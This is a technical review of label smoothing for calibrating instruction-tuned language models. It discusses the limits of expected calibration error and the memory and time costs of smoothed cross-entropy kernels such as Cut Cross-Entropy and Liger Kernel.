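The results tables in both Huang and colleagues' English study and their multilingual study give accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) but no AUROC or selective risk. They allow one weak inference, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. For the smoothed Gemma2-2B tuned on OpenHermes, average confidence is therefore at most about 56% on MMLU and at least about 77% on ARC-Easy, so the model is more confident on the test where it is more often right. This doesn't show whether it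 is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones within a single test, which a confidence threshold requires.

Anyone with the saved predictions could compute AUROC in minutes. The comparison should include a temperature-scaled model, because a single temperature can't change the ranking of answers by confidence when there are two options, and has only a limited effect on it when there are four. If smoothing and temperature scaling gave equal ECE but smoothing had a lower AUROC, temperature scaling would be the better choice for a system that sometimes declines to answer.

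### Limits of expected calibration error

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. In the four-answer example, the smoothed model has an ECE of 0.02 because one bin holds both its right and wrong answers. With bins narrow enough to separate the four answers, its ECE would be 0.50.

Narrow bins create a different problem on real tests. When a bin holds few answers, the share that are correct varies by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero. With 15 evenly filled bins, chance alone contributes roughly 0.01 on 14,000 questions, 0.03 on 2,000 and 0.08 on 300. Several smoothed models in the English study scored between 0.012 and 0.020 on MMLU, close to what chance alone would produce, so the differences between them mean little. Jin and colleagues' exam test had 2,000 questions, so its ECEs of 0.022 and 0.029 after temperature scaling are about as low as anyone could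 expect.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.6 gets an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which questions to answer. The low ECE in the CogCalib experiments may partly reflect confidence that varies little between questions.

Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It requires no bins, and it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Because it combines the two in one number, a large gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. In the four-answer example, the score improves from 0.44 to 0.25 even though the ordering gets worse, so AUROC should still be reported separately.

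All of these measures use probabilities that most users never see. In a chat, confidence usually appears in words, such as "I'm certain" or "about 90% sure", and Jia and colleagues cite recent evidence that such statements can differ substantially from the confidence in the logits. Smoothing has no obvious way to correct these statements. If the recorded answer begins "I'm certain", the smoothed target still strongly favours those words and doesn't favour "I think" over other alternatives. The model could become less confident in its choice of words and still write that it is certain.

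## Memory and time cost of the smoothed loss

Label smoothing adds almost no memory use or training time to instruction tuning if the training code is written for it. The demanding part is the loss calculation, which can take tens of gigabytes of memory when a model has a large vocabulary, with or without smoothing. Cut Cross-Entropy, a program that avoids most of this memory use, didn't support smoothing, so Huang and colleagues wrote a version that does. In their benchmark, it needs 1,164 MB, while PyTorch, a widely used training library, needs 16,000 to 28,000 MB for the same calculation.

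### The table of logits

A language model generating text needs logits for only one position at a time. In training, it predicts every position at once, so the loss calculation normally fills a table of logits with one row per training token and one column per vocabulary entry. For Gemma2-2B, with 8,192 training tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, the table holds 2.1 billion logits and takes 4,000 MB at two bytes per number (counting 1 MB as 1,048,576 bytes). Standard code also keeps probabilities and gradients in tables of the same shape, so the total can be several times larger. The internal vectors that produce these logits take only 36 MB, and the output matrix takes 1,125 MB.

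*Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) puts the loss layer's share of training memory at 89% for Gemma 2 2B and 65% for Llama 3 8B. These shares seem to leave out the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Including them lowers the shares to about 70% and 29%, based on the paper's figures for a batch of 65,536 tokens.

The problem is much smaller for models with small vocabularies. With Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one copy of the table for 8,192 training tokens takes only 500 MB.

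### Computing the ordinary loss in pieces

The ordinary loss for one training token is

log Σ exp(z_i) − z_y

where z_y is the logit of the recorded token. The first term, the log-sum-exp, depends on every logit, but a program can build it up gradually and discard each logit after adding it in.

Cut Cross-Entropy, which Wijmans and colleagues introduced, avoids storing the full table of logits in the main memory of the graphics processor (GPU). It uses a custom kernel, a small program that runs directly on the GPU, to compute the logits one block at a time in the much smaller, faster memory on the chip. The kernel updates the log-sum-exp after each block. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the kernel calculates each block of logits again.

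The repeated calculation adds little time, because the kernel moves far less data to and from main memory. On an A100 GPU, computing the loss and its gradients took 145 ms, against 143 ms for PyTorch code that a compiler had merged into fewer steps. Memory use fell from 16,000 MB to 1,164 MB. The gradients for the output matrix and the internal vectors take up 1,161 MB, so no method could use less than that in this test.

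*Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the table into groups of training tokens. For each group, the program computes all the logits, replaces them with gradients and then reuses the space for the next group. Their formula sets the group size at 128 tokens for the Gemma2-2B example, and each group's logits take up 62.5 MB. Smaller groups save memory but leave the GPU less work to do in parallel. This design can easily include smoothing, because each group has complete rows of logits.

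### Adding the smoothing term

Written in terms of logits, the smoothed loss is

log Σ exp(z_i) − (1 − β) × z_y − (β/V) × Σ z_i

Huang and colleagues argue that the last term makes the existing memory-saving methods unworkable, because every logit now contributes directly to the loss. That overstates the difficulty. Cut Cross-Entropy already computes every logit for the log-sum-exp, so it only needs to add them up before discarding them. Huang and colleagues' kernel does exactly this. For each block, it

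1. computes the logits by multiplying the internal vectors by part of the output matrix;
2. merges the block's log-sum-exp into the running value for each training token;
3. adds (1 − β) times the recorded token's logit to a second running value, if that token is in the block;
4. adds β/V times the sum of the block's logits to the same value.

After the last block, the loss is the first running value minus the second. The calculation below uses the vocabulary of "Paris", "Lyon", "Rome" and "banana", with "Paris" as the recorded token, β = 0.1 and two words per block.

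| Block | Logits | Log-sum-exp so far | Weighted logits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Lyon | 3, 1 | 3.127 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.025 × 4 = 2.800 |
| Rome, banana | 1, 0 | 3.278 | 2.800 + 0.025 × 1 = 2.825 |

The smoothed loss is 3.278 − 2.825 = 0.453. With a full-size vocabulary, the kernel stores these two quantities for each training token instead of 256,000 logits.

### The backward pass and the gradient filter

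The gradient on each logit is the token's probability minus its target, so smoothing changes only what the kernel subtracts. With smoothing, the kernel subtracts β/V from every token's probability and a further 1 − β from the recorded token's. The code change is very small, but it works poorly with a shortcut that Huang and colleagues adopted from Cut Cross-Entropy.

Wijmans and colleagues' kernel skips a block of the backward pass if every gradient in it is smaller than 2^(−12), or about 0.00024. They found that token probabilities typically fall below this threshold by about the 50th most likely token, so the kernel can skip most blocks. For the ordinary loss, the skipped values usually add up to very little. Smoothing adds a small upward push to each unlikely token. For Gemma2-2B, each push is about 1/600 of the threshold, but together they add up to almost 0.1, so skipping them removes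 much of what distinguishes the smoothed loss from the ordinary one.

If the filter drops these gradients, training can end at a different distribution. A model that gives the recorded token a probability of 0.9 and every other token less than 0.00024 would produce almost no gradient, even if it spread the remaining 0.1 over 500 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The loss would still limit the recorded token's probability, but it would no longer pull the other probabilities towards a uniform distribution.

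In the benchmark, the filter appears to skip as much with smoothing as without it. The backward pass took 49.3 ms with smoothing and 49.2 ms without, compared with about 177 ms in both cases when Huang and colleagues turned the filter off. They describe no separate step that restores the skipped gradients.

Huang and colleagues compared training runs using LLaMA3.2-3B, Alpaca and β = 0.1. A chart on their slides shows almost identical loss and gradient size for their kernel and standard PyTorch over roughly 800 steps. Either the missing gradient contributions had little effect in such a short run, or the code restores them in a way the paper doesn't describe. The comparison doesn't include calibration or the probability of unlikely tokens, where a difference would matter most. Since the team adapted its training code to use the kernel, the same uncertainty may also apply to its calibration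 results.

Wijmans and colleagues found a related problem in pretraining, where the filter left rare tokens without gradients and worsened predictions on held-out text. They fixed this by turning the filter off for the output matrix and adding numbers more precisely. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't need the fix, but they didn't test smoothing, which acts mainly on those same unlikely tokens.

### Measured memory and time

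Huang and colleagues ran their benchmark on an H100 GPU, with 8,192 training tokens and the dimensions of Gemma2-2B. The table covers only the loss and its gradients.

| Method | Memory, β = 0 | Memory, β > 0 | Time, β = 0 | Time, β > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' kernel | 1,164 MB | 1,164 MB | 72.9 ms | 72.9 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | 1,164 MB | not supported | 72.4 ms | not supported |
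| Liger Kernel | 5,349 MB | 5,349 MB | 154.8 ms | 155.0 ms |
| PyTorch, compiled | 8,000 MB | 16,000 MB | 55.0 ms | 62.3 ms |
| PyTorch, standard | 28,000 MB | 28,000 MB | 96.0 ms | 104.9 ms |

With smoothing, the new kernel uses about 7% of the compiled version's memory and takes 10.6 ms longer. This delay hardly matters because, according to Wijmans and colleagues, a full training pass takes on the order of seconds even for a 2-billion-parameter model. With the filter off, which is the safer setting for smoothing, the kernel takes 201.5 ms, longer than any other method in the table but still a small part of a training step.

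Smoothing doubled the compiled version's memory in this benchmark, from 8,000 to 16,000 MB. However, Wijmans and colleagues measured 16,000 MB for compiled PyTorch without smoothing, using the same dimensions and a nearly identical PyTorch version. Their compiled runs also needed about four copies of the table for Mistral NeMo, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 Mini, so the higher figure wasn't specific to Gemma. The doubling therefore probably reflects how the compiler arranged one calculation, and other setups may not show it. In the standard version, smoothing added about 9% to the time but no memory.

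The two benchmarks also disagree about Liger Kernel. Wijmans and colleagues measured 1,474 MB and 304 ms on their slower GPU. The lower memory figure is closer to what one would expect from groups with only 62.5 MB of logits. A different software version or number format could explain the gap. Huang and colleagues say their kernel needs over 75% less memory than Liger Kernel, but the saving would be only 21% against 1,474 MB.

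With any of these losses, instruction tuning can also use less memory and time if the program removes tokens that don't count towards the loss before computing logits. Wijmans and colleagues found that common programs compute logits for these tokens, such as those in the prompt, and then set their loss to zero. Removing them first cut compiled PyTorch's memory on Alpaca from 16,000 to 7,337 MB and its time from 143 to 53 ms. This also works with smoothing, because ignored positions have no smoothing penalty either.

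### The sum of logits without a new kernel

There is also a way to get the sum of the logits without computing them one by one. Each logit is the product of the internal vector h and one column of the output matrix, so

Σ z_i = h · s

where s is the sum of all the columns. For Gemma2-2B's dimensions, s has only 2,304 entries, and the training program needs to compute it just once per update. The smoothed loss then becomes

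smoothed loss = ordinary loss + β × (z_y − h · s / V)

The bracket contains the recorded token's logit minus the average logit. In the four-word example, the ordinary loss is 0.278 and the average logit is 1.25, so the smoothed loss is 0.278 + 0.1 × (3 − 1.25) = 0.453, as before. Any program that returns the ordinary loss could therefore add smoothing with a few extra lines and no table of logits. A simple version might need a temporary second copy of the output matrix's gradient, which would take another 1,125 MB here.

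The gradient filter would have to be off for this too. Otherwise the extra term would keep pushing up the probabilities of unlikely tokens, because the filter would remove the ordinary loss's downward push that should eventually balance it.

The shortcut fails for models that cap their logits, as Gemma2-2B normally does. The cap changes each logit by a different amount, so h · s no longer gives the right sum. A kernel that works in blocks can apply the cap to each logit before adding it to the sum, as Wijmans and colleagues' kernel does for Gemma 2.

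### Support in training libraries

PyTorch's standard cross-entropy loss has had a label smoothing setting since version 1.10, according to the GitHub thread in which kaiyuyue (2018) requested it. This loss takes the full table of logits as input, so it doesn't solve the memory problem.

PyTorch's *LinearCrossEntropyLoss*, added in version 2.13, combines the multiplication by the output matrix with the loss and accepts a smoothing rate. According to PyTorch's release notes, it cuts peak memory by up to a factor of four for models with large vocabularies. Users have to turn on the memory-saving mode, since the default still builds the whole table. PyTorch recommends this mode when the number of training tokens is at least the hidden size and the vocabulary is larger than the hidden size. The Gemma2-2B example meets both conditions.

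The memory-saving mode supports only some settings and falls back to the full table with a warning for the others. The limitations listed in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.linear_cross_entropy* don't include smoothing, but it is still worth checking for the warning when using the two together.

Liger Kernel is the more established option. Hsu and colleagues report that several popular training tools include it, such as Hugging Face's Trainer and TRL, Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory, and that users can normally turn it on with one setting. The smoothing rate is a separate setting, so it's worth checking that the tool passes it to Liger Kernel's loss. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.functional.cross_entropy_loss* calls Liger Kernel directly and has arguments for a smoothing rate and a logit cap.
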